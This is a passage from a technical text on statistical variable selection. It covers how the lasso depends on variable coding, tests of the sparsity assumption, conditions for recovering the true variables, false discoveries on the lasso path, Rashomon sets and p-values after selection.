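With the first clinic as baseline, the coefficients are 5 and 5, so L0 is 2. With the second as baseline, the constant is 5 and the coefficients are −5 for the first clinic and 0 for the third, so L0 is 1. (The constant doesn't count, because methods normally keep it without a penalty.)

Least squares predicts 0, 5 and 5 under both codings. The lasso's predictions can differ, because it penalizes the gap between the first clinic and the others twice in the first coding and only once in the second. Suppose that every patient's outcome equals the clinic's average and that $\lambda = 10$. A selected indicator's inner product with the residuals must equal 10 in absolute value, so with ten patients per clinic, the prediction for that indicator's clinic is off by 1. In the first coding this applies to clinics 2 and 3, whose predictions are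 therefore 4. The residuals must sum to zero, so the prediction for clinic 1 is 2. In the second coding it applies only to clinic 1, whose prediction is 1, and the predictions for the other two are 4.5.

| Method | Baseline | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | either | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 10$ | clinic 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 10$ | clinic 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
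| Lasso, $\lambda = 20$ | clinic 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 20$ | clinic 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At $\lambda = 20$, an analyst who used the first coding would report that the clinic makes no difference. Best subset selection also depends on the coding. If it can keep only one indicator, it fits the data perfectly with the second coding but not with the first.

The choice of baseline is often less risky when there are many categories. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Sparsity* that if most categories have the same effect, a baseline picked at random will probably be one of them. But they also describe a case where no baseline helps. Suppose the outcome jumps at age 50 and is otherwise flat, and the data contain an indicator for every age from 20 to 79. Then 30 coefficients are nonzero whichever age is the baseline, even though a single indicator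 for "50 or older" would capture the jump.

### Units and zero points

A tumour's diameter might have a coefficient of 2 per centimetre, which is the same effect as 0.2 per millimetre. The lasso penalty on that coefficient is ten times smaller in millimetres, so changing units can bring a variable into the selected set. Most software therefore divides each column by its standard deviation before fitting the model.

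Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it makes the lasso's penalty depend on how common a trait is. The standard deviation of an indicator is 0.5 for a trait that half the patients have and about 0.1 for a trait that one patient in a hundred has. After standardising, the lasso penalises the common trait about five times as heavily as the rare one when both shift the outcome by the same amount.

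Centring a column means subtracting a constant from it, often the mean. If the column enters the model only by itself, centring changes only the model's constant. If the analyst then computes squares or products, centring can change the number of terms the model needs. The function $(x - 3)^2$ is a single term if the analyst subtracts 3 before squaring, but it equals $x^2 - 6x + 9$, which has two terms besides the constant. Likewise, $(x - 3)(z - 2)$ is one term if both columns are centred before multiplying, and three terms besides the constant if they are not.

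The Lorenz equations depend on the choice of zero points in the same way. If an instrument recorded $x$ with an offset of 1, so the data contained $u = x - 1$, the same motion would need eleven terms in $u$, $y$ and $z$ instead of seven. The library would still contain all eleven, but the search would have to find longer equations.

### What recoding did to three published studies

Kolesár and his co-authors measured how much these choices matter in economics, where researchers often want the effect of one variable while holding many others fixed:

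$$Y = D\beta + W\gamma + U$$

Here $D$ is the variable of interest, $\beta$ is its effect, $W$ is the table of controls and $U$ is the noise. Sparsity-based methods select a few controls and use them to estimate $\beta$, usually by a procedure called double selection.

The survey covered the 50 most cited empirical papers that cited the main methodological work, and 47 of them used such methods. Among the 35 papers where the numbers of controls and observations could be worked out, only one had more controls than observations. With each paper weighted equally, 62% of the specifications had less than one control for every five observations. In 76%, a reader could not reconstruct the columns of $W$ from the text.

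The team then re-analysed three studies, on abortion and crime in US states, on war casualties and the jobs of Black workers in the American South, and on moral values and voting. All three tables of control variables contained redundant columns, and the original researchers had dropped enough of them to remove the redundancy. In the crime data, nine of the 303 columns could be dropped without losing information, and there were about $3 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose the nine. Least squares gives the same $\beta$ for every choice.

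The table shows the lowest and highest estimates that Kolesár and colleagues found by dropping different columns, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Least squares | Sparse method, original coding | Lowest after recoding | Highest after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 (0.118) | −0.109 (0.093) |
| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 (0.045) | −0.054 (0.047) |
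| Murder | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 (0.140) | −0.061 (0.149) |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs (%) | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 (0.126) | 0.657 (0.153) |

The estimated effect of abortion on property crime is three standard errors below zero under one coding and little more than one below under another, so its statistical significance depends on the choice of columns. The jobs estimate moved by more than three standard errors, depending on how the team ordered the indicators for states and years. That study kept the controls with large t-statistics in a least-squares fit instead of using the lasso, so the problem is not limited to one penalty.

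Moving the zero point before taking powers affected the crime results even more. Shifting it by up to one standard deviation either way produced violent crime estimates from −0.239 (0.105) to 0.107 (0.093). The voting results were steadier. Changing the baseline categories moved them by a third to a half of a standard error, though using indicators for random groups of categories moved them by more than 0.9 of a standard error.

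The standard errors don't include any of this variation, because they treat the coding as given.

A sparse coding is also unlikely to arise by chance. The theory behind these methods requires that $s$ controls can replace all $p$ with little loss, where $s$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{p}/\log p$, though it doesn't require exact zeros. That ratio is about 3 for the 294 controls in the crime data. The condition restricts only the rate of growth, so 3 is only a rough guide to how short the list has to be. Kolesár and his co-authors took a model with a single nonzero coefficient and applied a random rotation, which replaces the columns with mixtures of the originals. With 50 or more columns, the chance that the result still meets the condition is on the order of $10^{-21}$ or less.

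However, researchers choose columns that mean something to them rather than rotating their data at random, and effects may well be sparser in those columns. The calculation is therefore a better argument against accepting a software default for the coding than against sparse models built on knowledge of the subject.

### Two tests of the sparsity assumption

When there are fewer controls than observations, least squares provides something to compare a sparse estimate with. If the sparsity assumption holds, both methods estimate the same $\beta$, and the sparse method is merely less noisy. A large difference between them is then evidence against sparsity. If the noise has equal variance throughout, the test statistic is approximately

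$$z = \frac{\hat\beta_{\text{LS}} - \hat\beta_{\text{sparse}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{LS}}^2 - s_{\text{sparse}}^2}}$$

where the two $s$ terms are the standard errors. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects sparsity at the 5% level. This is a version of the Hausman test, which economists have used since the 1970s. For violent crime it gives 0.166 / 0.747 = 0.22, nowhere near rejection. But least squares is so imprecise on these data that almost any sparse estimate would have passed.

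The other test compares how well the two methods fit. Least squares always has a smaller sum of squared errors than the lasso, since it uses every column, and part of the difference is only fitted noise. The test subtracts the part that noise would explain:

$$T = \frac{\text{RSS}_{\text{lasso}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{LS}} - \sum_i e_i^2 P_{ii}}{\sqrt{2\sum_{i \ne j} e_i^2 e_j^2 P_{ij}^2}}$$

RSS is the sum of squared errors, $e_i$ is the lasso's error for observation $i$, and $P$ is the matrix that turns outcomes into least-squares predictions. The test rejects sparsity at the 5% level if $T$ is above 1.645. In a regression with 576 observations of equal leverage, 294 columns, and independent noise of variance 1, fitting noise would lower the sum by about 294, give or take 17. If least squares lowers it by more than 322, the columns that the lasso left out probably contain real information.

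Researchers can apply this second test to the regression for the outcome or to the one that predicts $D$ from the controls, and double selection needs both to be sparse. With the original codings, at least one of the three tests rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. Running three tests raises the risk of a false alarm, but the smallest p-value was below 0.5% in all six cases. For five outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every recoding. In simulations where sparsity held, the tests rejected it no more than about 6% of the time. It is unknown how often they reject sparsity when it fails, so passing them is only weak evidence that it holds.

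For violent crime and murder, only the regression for $D$ failed. A few controls may be enough to account for crime, but not for which states had high abortion rates.

This probably explains why the sparse estimates look so precise. If the assumptions hold and the noise has equal variance, sparsity can at best multiply the standard error by about $\sqrt{1 - p/n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. For the crime data, that is a 30% reduction, but the lasso-based standard error for violent crime was 85% below that of least squares. The full set of controls leaves almost no variation in the abortion rate for estimating its effect. Omitting most of the controls restores that variation but may also restore the confounding.

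With $p/n = 0.2$, the reduction is only 11%. Kolesár and colleagues therefore advise using plain least squares, with standard errors designed for many controls, unless there are nearly as many controls as observations. They also object to reporting a sparse estimate alongside a least-squares estimate as a robustness check, because a disagreement between the two counts against the sparse estimate.

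Their advice doesn't cover the hospital, where candidates outnumber patients, so least squares has no unique solution and the analyst can't run either test. The analyst has to restrict the coefficients somehow, such as by assuming sparsity or limiting their size, and the researchers ask for a justification from the subject matter for whichever restriction is chosen. They are less worried about prediction, because a test sample shows whether a coding has made predictions worse but can't reveal whether it has distorted an effect estimate or a list that people mean to interpret.

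### The bet on sparsity

The best-known defence of assuming sparsity is the "bet on sparsity", which Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman made in their 2001 textbook on statistical learning. In Tibshirani's restatement, quoted by Gelman (2013), lasso-type methods can estimate the coefficients efficiently if most of them are zero, but no method can recover them without a lot of data per coefficient if most are nonzero. One may as well, then, use a method that works when most are zero.

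An example with 100 candidates shows how much sparsity matters. Suppose the columns are orthonormal, noise gives each least-squares coefficient an error with a variance of 1, and the squares of the true coefficients sum to 100. In the sparse case, four coefficients equal 5 and the rest are zero. In the dense case, all 100 have a size of 1. Least squares and a model with no variables both have an expected squared error of 100 in either case. With the best penalty for each case, ridge regression has an error of 50 in both, while the lasso has an error of about 17 in the sparse case and 70 in the dense case.

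Choosing the lasso over ridge regression gains 33 if the truth is sparse and loses 20 if it is dense. That is a decent bet for someone who doesn't know which is the case, but the loss is real because ridge regression still removes half the error in the dense case. With ten times as much data it would remove about 90%, so the claim that nothing works in the dense case is true only when data are scarce.

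The argument justifies a choice of method but gives no reason to believe that the world is sparse. Gelman asks what happens to the bet in social science, where he thinks no coefficient is zero. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright, 2015) gives a later version of the principle that adds the condition about coding, because the bet loses when the truth is "not sparse in the chosen bases". Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, quote that passage and note that approximate sparsity, with a few important variables and many that hardly matter, is often enough, though they still call it a very strong assumption.

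Good prediction does not show that the true coefficients are sparse. In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) studied a model with hidden variables in which the true coefficients are not sparse at all. The lasso still produced short formulas with favourable bounds on their prediction error.

### Do economic data favour short lists?

Instead of assuming sparsity, one can try to estimate it. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, did so on six well-known datasets using a spike-and-slab prior:

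$$\beta_j \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - q \end{cases}$$

The probability of inclusion, $q$, measures how dense the model is, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\gamma^2$ controls how far the model shrinks the coefficients it keeps. The researchers gave uniform priors between 0 and 1 to both $q$ and the share of the outcome's variance that the candidates explain. The data could therefore support either a few large coefficients or many small ones.

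| Outcome | Candidates | Observations | What the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | $q$ near 0.23, but no clear set of variables |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | Dense |
| Return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Almost no information about $q$ |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million | An intermediate $q$, but no clear set |
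| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
| US court rulings on seized property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Kolesár and his co-authors re-analysed the same murder data, and their test of the outcome regression didn't reject sparsity either, with a p-value of 43%. Even in this sparse case, the leading candidate, squared income, was in the model only 65% of the time.

In the industrial production data, a $q$ of 0.23 suggests about 30 variables, but which 30 could not be determined from the data. Averaging over many models usually predicted new data better than picking one small model. Giannone and colleagues also found that restricting $q$ to low values made some variables stand out more clearly, so assuming sparsity makes the results look sparser. They analysed the variables as economists normally code them, because any model can be made sparse by choosing a suitable coding afterwards.

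Their result depends on the bell-shaped distribution for the nonzero coefficients, which makes small values common. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, responded to an earlier draft by replacing that distribution with a Student t-distribution, which allows more large values, and rerunning the analysis on five of the datasets. With the heaviest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 candidates for industrial production were in the model more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 of 138 to 30.

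They also added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. Under the original prior, these columns appeared less than 4% of the time in the murder model, but about 55% of the time in the growth data, and 71% and 48% of the time for the return on shares over Treasury bills. A model that includes a variable with a coefficient very close to zero fits about as well as one that omits it, so the fit gives little basis for excluding the variable. A high inclusion probability is therefore weak evidence that a variable matters.

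The reply doesn't establish that the data are sparse. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random columns per dataset and did not check whether the shorter lists predicted better. Giannone and his co-authors had also tried a mixture of two bell curves, one wide and one narrow, and reported results similar to their main ones. In their simulations, the original prior usually recovered the right share of nonzero coefficients, but when the signal was weak, it tended to make the model look too sparse.

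Fava and Lopes say they question the robustness of the original conclusion but don't contradict it. In most of these datasets, the number of variables that belong in the model depends partly on the prior, and neither team could confidently identify those variables.

### What to record before running a selection

An analyst who reports only the selected set has left out much of what produced it. The following details let someone else rebuild the candidates:

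- The number of candidates and observations, and any variables that the method had to keep.
- The unit of each measurement, and whether the software standardised the columns.
- The baseline of each categorical variable, or the groups of categories that share an indicator.
- The constant subtracted from each variable before taking powers or products, and the full list of those terms.
- The redundant or duplicate columns that the analyst or the software removed, and the rule for removing them. If the rule depends on column order, the order too.
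- The reason for expecting a few of these particular columns to be enough.

For the hospital, the last entry might be that one or two biological processes drive the outcome. That would be a reason to expect few underlying factors, but a poor reason to expect only a few relevant texture measurements, since hundreds of them may reflect the same process.

It also helps to name a handful of equally reasonable codings and run the selection on each. This won't cover every possibility, and if none of the codings is sparse, their agreement is not reassuring. The analyst should record the codings before seeing any results, because with trillions available, somebody who chooses afterwards has a good chance of finding one that gives the list they hoped for.

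## When the right variables are found, and when several lists fit equally well

A selection method can return the wrong variables even when the candidates are coded well and the true model uses only a few of them. To find the right ones, the method needs enough data, true coefficients large enough to stand out from the noise, and limited correlation between the true variables and the false ones (candidates whose true coefficient is zero). Researchers have worked out these requirements most fully for the lasso.

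### Enough data and large enough coefficients

The easiest case has independent, normally distributed candidates. For this case, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the sample size that separates failure from success:

$$n = 2s\log(p - s) + s + 1$$

Here $s$ is the number of true variables, $p$ is the number of candidates, and log is the natural logarithm. As the problem grows, the chance that the lasso recovers the true set approaches 1 with more data than this and 0 with less.

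For six true variables among 1,000 candidates, the formula gives $12 \times 6.90 + 7$, or about 90 cases. Increasing the number of candidates to 100,000 raises this only to about 145, while doubling the number of true variables instead raises it to about 179. These numbers are only a guide, because the change from failure to success is gradual in problems of this size. When the candidates are correlated, Wainwright gives an upper and a lower limit instead of a single threshold.

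The true coefficients must also be large enough. Consider a lasso that minimizes half the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the average product of a standardised false column with the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of 994 such products is usually about 0.34. To keep every false variable out, $\lambda$ has to be at least that high. But if the candidates are independent, a true variable enters only if its coefficient, plus some noise, is larger than $\lambda$, so the lasso will usually miss a true coefficient of 0.2. Four times as much data would halve the $\lambda$ needed, and with it the smallest coefficient the lasso can reliably find.

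### A false variable that more data can't remove

Correlation can cause a failure that no amount of data fixes. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, identified when this happens with what they call the irrepresentable condition:

$$\left|C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\right| < 1$$

For standardised columns, $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the true variables, $C_{21}$ holds those between the false and true variables, and $\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})$ lists the signs of the true coefficients. The value for one false variable is the sum of the coefficients from regressing it on the true variables, with the sign reversed for each true variable that has a negative effect on the outcome. This sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every false variable.

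Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with three variables. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with a variance of 1, and let

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e$$

so that $x_3$ also has a variance of 1 and a covariance of ⅔ with each of the others. The outcome is $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus independent noise, which makes $x_3$ the false variable. Both signs are positive, so the condition's value is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, and the condition fails.

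With unlimited data, the lasso minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}E[\text{error}^2] + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$, where $E$ is the average over all possible cases. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the lasso left $x_3$ out, the other two coefficients would each shrink by 0.1, to 1.9 and 2.9. The residual would be $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$ plus noise, and its covariance with $x_3$ would be $0.1 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.133$. A variable can stay out only if this covariance is no larger than $\lambda$, so $x_3$ has to enter. Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't keep $x_3$ out, because the covariance is always $\tfrac{4}{3}\lambda$.

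With all three variables in the model and all three coefficients positive, each variable's covariance with the residual must equal 0.1. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the true coefficients minus the estimates. Then

$$d_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}d_3 = 0.1, \qquad d_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}d_3 = 0.1, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}d_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}d_2 + d_3 = 0.1$$

The solution is $d_1 = d_2 = 0.3$ and $d_3 = -0.3$, so the lasso's coefficients are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. The lasso selects $x_3$ because one unit of it replaces two thirds of a unit each of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the penalty applies to a coefficient total of 1 instead of 4/3. The fit is slightly worse because $x_3$ also brings in $e$, but the objective is still lower. Excluding the unavoidable noise, it is 0.485 with $x_3$ and 0.490 without it.

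In a finite sample, the least-squares coefficient of $x_3$ is slightly negative about half the time. When it is, a narrow range of very small $\lambda$ excludes $x_3$. With more data, that range moves closer to zero but is no more likely to exist.

If the outcome is instead $y = -2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise, the condition's value is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $x_3$ left out, the coefficients are −1.9 and 2.9, and the residual is $-0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$ plus noise. Its covariance with $x_3$ is zero, so $x_3$ stays out.

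The correlations among the three variables are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't check the condition from the candidates alone. Checking it requires knowing the true variables and their signs, which the analyst is still trying to find. The condition is guaranteed for every choice of signs if all correlations are below $1/(2s - 1)$, where $s$ is the number of true variables. For six true variables, that means below 0.09, which real data rarely satisfy.

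Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how often the condition held. When one in eight candidates was a true variable, it held for 94% of the matrices with 16 candidates, 69% with 64 and 20% with 256. When half of the candidates were true variables, it held for 34% of the matrices with eight candidates and for none with 64 or more. Real data doesn't produce correlations this way, so the percentages mainly show how quickly the condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of true variables grows.

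The hospital's imaginary data, where tumour volume is the only true variable and 200 texture measurements are near copies of it, satisfy the condition. Regressing a standardised copy on volume gives $1/\sqrt{1.06} = 0.971$, which is less than 1. But noise can easily exceed the remaining margin of 0.029. If $\lambda$ is 1 (half of volume's coefficient), the noise in each copy's covariance with the residual has a standard deviation of $0.476/\sqrt{n}$. All 200 copies stay out of the model with 95% probability only when the margin is about 3.5 standard deviations, which takes about 3,400 patients, and the hospital has 100.

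Shrinkage causes the failure with $x_3$, so methods that shrink large coefficients less can avoid it. With unlimited data, best subset selection with a limit of two variables picks $x_1$ and $x_2$. The adaptive lasso also excludes $x_3$, because its initial estimate is close to zero. Zhao and Yu mention a compromise that worked in their simulations, where the lasso shortens the list and best subset selection then chooses from the remaining variables.

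### Choosing the penalty strength

So far $\lambda$ has been given, but an analyst has to choose it, usually by cross-validation. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, describe the usual steps:

- Split the data at random into five to ten parts, called folds.
- Leave out one fold, fit the lasso on the others for every value of $\lambda$ under consideration, and predict the outcomes in the fold left out.
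- Repeat this for each fold, and average the prediction errors for each $\lambda$.
- Choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error, and refit the lasso with it on all the data.

The lowest average error is a biased estimate of the final model's error, partly because it is the best of many noisy numbers. Mullainathan and Spiess therefore measure the error on a separate sample that they did not use to make the choice.

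The one-standard-error rule picks the largest $\lambda$ whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. This shortens the list, but it is only a rule of thumb. How much the rule raises $\lambda$ depends on how precisely cross-validation estimates the error, which has little to do with how many of the selected variables are false.

Information criteria avoid splitting the data. They score each model on the path by its fit plus a charge for each of its $k$ selected variables:

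$$\text{AIC} = n\log(\text{RSS}/n) + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\log(\text{RSS}/n) + k\log n$$

RSS is the sum of squared errors. When least squares adds one irrelevant variable, the first term falls by more than 2 in about 16% of samples, which is enough for AIC to accept the variable. With 100 cases, BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, requires a fall of 4.6, which happens in about 3% of samples. With 10,000 cases it requires 9.2, which happens in about 0.2%. If the number of candidates is fixed, best subset selection with BIC therefore finds the true set given enough cases. But with 100 cases and a thousand irrelevant candidates, about 30 would pass if tested one at a time.

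Cross-validation usually leaves too many variables in the model because it chooses $\lambda$ for the best prediction, which often requires a lower value than excluding the false variables does. The earlier sparse example, with 100 candidates of which four are true, shows how much these two goals can conflict.

| $\lambda$ | False variables selected, on average | Chance of selecting all four true variables | Expected squared error |
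|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13 | over 99% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 98% | 29 |
| 3.5 | 0.04 | 76% | 52 |

The lasso predicts best at a $\lambda$ of about 1.5, where three quarters of the variables on its list are false. The 13 false variables add little error because their coefficients are small, whereas every increase in $\lambda$ shrinks all four large coefficients further. When $\lambda$ is large enough to remove every false variable, the prediction error is three times as large. Zhao and Yu cite a proof by Leng and colleagues that, with orthogonal columns, the $\lambda$ that gives the best coefficient estimates does not reliably select the right variables, even with unlimited data. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because researchers have to choose how many units may be active at a time.

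The longer list almost certainly contains all four true variables, so the analyst can still use it as a shortlist for further testing.

### False variables that enter early

Extra variables often come before some of the right ones, so an analyst can't simply cut the list short to remove them. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that this happens even when the candidates are independent and the signal is strong. They simulated 1,010 cases with 1,000 independent candidates and a noise variance of 1. Two hundred candidates had a coefficient of 4, and the rest had zero.

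Least squares easily separates the true variables from the false ones. Its estimates are off by about a third on average, so the 200 largest practically always belong to the 200 true variables. On the lasso path, by contrast, the first false variable entered after only about 32 true ones on average, and in each of the 100 runs it entered before the lasso had found 44% of the true variables. By the time the last true variable entered, at least 22 false ones had entered too, and on average 15% of the list was false.

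Noise in the data can't be the main cause, because the same thing happens in data without noise. The lasso begins by comparing the candidates' correlations with the outcome, which contains the effects of all 200 true variables. Those effects have a combined variance of $200 \times 4^2 = 3{,}200$, which acts as noise when the method evaluates any one candidate. The average product of a candidate and the outcome is about 4 for a true variable and 0 for a false one, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{3{,}200/1{,}010} = 1.8$ in both cases. The largest of the 800 false variables' products will be about 6, and only around 25 of the 200 true variables will exceed it.

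As the path continues, the lasso selects more true variables but shrinks their coefficients, so much of their effect stays in the residual. Su and colleagues call this remaining effect "shrinkage noise". Some false variables correlate with it by chance, so the lasso selects them too. Penalizing the number of variables instead of the size of their coefficients avoids the problem when the signal is strong enough.

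They also proved that no choice of $\lambda$ avoids this problem. If the proportion of candidates that are true variables stays fixed as the problem grows, the lasso can't find a given share of the true variables without also selecting some minimum number of false ones. With 15% of the candidates true and three cases for every ten candidates, the lasso can't find more than about 68% of the true variables at any $\lambda$.

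This doesn't contradict Wainwright's threshold, because the simulation had far fewer than the roughly 2,875 cases the threshold requires for 200 true variables among 1,000. A sparser test had 18 true variables among 1,000, all with large coefficients, and 250 cases, just below the threshold of 267. On average, 13.4% of the selected variables were false when the last true variable entered. Even with the noise removed, the lasso recovered the exact set in only 75% of runs.

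### Different lists from the same kind of data

In real data nobody knows the true set of variables, but an analyst can repeat a selection on different samples and compare the lists. Mullainathan and Spiess did this with 51,808 homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, using 150 variables to predict the logarithm of each home's value. They divided the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and ran the lasso on each. They used the same $\lambda$, chosen beforehand, for every part, so any differences between the lists came from the homes in each part.

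Each run used fewer than half of the variables, but the selection varied from one part of the data to another, with few stable patterns. The predictions were about equally good every time. Variables such as the number of rooms and the floor area can substitute for each other, so small differences between samples determine which one enters the model. Cameron (2019) writes in the lecture slides *Machine Learning in Economics* that the lasso only gets the prediction right and does not pick the "correct" regressors.

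Each part has 5,000 homes, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the problem. The problem is usually worse in genetics, where there are many more candidate variables and far fewer cases. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) examined a well-known study that had ranked genes by their correlation with patients' outcomes and built a predictor from the top 70. They used its data on 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and defined a good outcome as five years without the cancer spreading.

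They used the original method to build new predictors from lower-ranked genes. Seven other sets of 70 genes predicted as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. To check that this didn't depend on one particular split, they randomly divided the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing, 1,000 times. In more than 70% of these divisions, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70. But a test on 19 patients can't detect small differences in accuracy, so the sets may not be equally accurate.

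The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were in the ranking. Two lists from different groups of 77 patients shared an average of 33.7 genes, even though the groups had at least 58 patients in common. Resampling the patients with replacement, which is closer to drawing new groups, reduced the overlap to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share about 0.8, so the ranking carries information, but most of a list would change if another hospital repeated the study.

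Ein-Dor and colleagues explain this with three properties of the data. Many genes are related to the outcome (1,234 by their test), their correlations with it are similar, and each correlation is uncertain. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a sampling error of about 0.1, so sampling error alone can easily move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking.

Lists that predict about equally well can also differ in length. *GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026) predicted deaths from health survey data with 76 candidate variables. Its method, which lets related variables enter or leave together, kept 23 variables, and the lasso with a cross-validated $\lambda$ kept 44. The same type of tree-based model was trained on each list and scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shorter list scored 0.416 on the American data and the longer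 one 0.406. On British data the scores were 0.142 and 0.150. The shorter list was also more stable between subsamples (0.593 against 0.382 on a measure where higher is better).

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call the existence of many different models with nearly equal accuracy the Rashomon effect. Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest:

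$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

$F$ is the class of models, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model in $F$, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, which the analyst chooses.

The Rashomon set can be enormous. In the hospital example, the average of any six of volume's 200 near copies predicts the score almost as well as volume itself. There are about 82 billion ways to choose those six. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the set includes all of the resulting formulas and the one that uses volume alone.

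In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that if the data allow many different models to be accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for a person to understand. She concluded that an organisation should look for that model instead of using a complicated one and trying to explain it afterwards. The hospital's data fit her argument well, because the set of accurate models contains a one-variable formula that any doctor can read.

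A large Rashomon set makes an accurate sparse model likely but doesn't guarantee one. This inference works when simple models are scattered widely among the possible ones, so that a large set almost certainly includes some. Suppose instead that 100 orthonormal candidate variables all have a true coefficient of 1. Dropping any one of them adds 1 to the squared error. With a tolerance of 10, the Rashomon set includes all of the roughly $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ lists of 90 variables, but no shorter list.

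Whether a sparse model is in the set also depends on the tolerance. In the housing data, Mullainathan and Spiess trained several methods on 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. The lasso explained 43.3% of the variance, least squares 41.7%, a random forest 45.5% and a combination of methods 45.9%. The lasso is 2.6 percentage points below the best result, so it is in the set if the tolerance is three points but not if it is one.

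A large Rashomon set helps a user who only needs predictions. The clinic can pick the list with the cheapest tests, or the one its doctors understand best, and lose almost no accuracy.

The same fact is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the world, because if billions of lists predict about equally well, whether a variable appears on one of them is weak evidence of whether it matters. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the top 70 genes as the main targets for new cancer drugs, and should look for targets in the much longer list of genes related to survival.

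A claim is safer if it holds for every model in the set. For example, all of the hospital's 82 billion texture lists track tumour size. To find out whether a variable is necessary for prediction, an analyst can remove it, refit the model and see how much the error rises. Efron did this with 348 genes at once, and the error didn't rise, so none of those genes was necessary for predicting prostate cancer. The genes may still be related to the disease. To test for that, statisticians use methods such as resampling and knockoffs (artificial variables that mimic the candidates but are known to be irrelevant).

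## Checking a selection for variables that entered by chance

Suppose that none of the hospital's 1,000 measurements had anything to do with how its 100 patients fared. Each measurement would still have some correlation with the score in the sample. For a normally distributed variable that is unrelated to the outcome, the sample correlation $r$ in $n$ cases follows a known distribution, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) takes as its starting point:

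$$r^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)$$

With 100 cases, a variable unrelated to the outcome typically has a sample correlation with it of about 0.1 in either direction. But a selection method picks the largest correlation, and among 1,000 independent variables of this kind the largest is typically about 0.33. A real variable with a sample correlation of 0.2 would rank behind about 46 of them. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) also warns that, with enough candidates, the strongest noise variable can have a larger sample correlation than every true one.

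Combinations of noise variables fit even better. Least squares on the six strongest would account for more than a third of the variance in the score among these 100 patients, and for none of it among new patients. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) proposes a check for this. Its example is a lasso whose fitted values had a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome. The check compares that correlation with the distribution of the highest correlation that the best subset of the same size could reach if the outcome were pure noise. If the real fit doesn't exceed the 95th percentile of that distribution, it is hard to claim that the selected variables have any real relationship to the outcome.

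### P-values after selection

The ordinary p-value for a correlation of 0.33 in 100 cases is 0.0007, which is the chance that a noise variable picked before seeing the data would correlate at least that strongly with the outcome. But the analyst picked the best of 1,000 variables, and the best of 1,000 noise variables reaches 0.33 about half the time. Regression software doesn't account for the search either when someone selects variables and then refits the model on the same cases, so the p-values it reports are too small.

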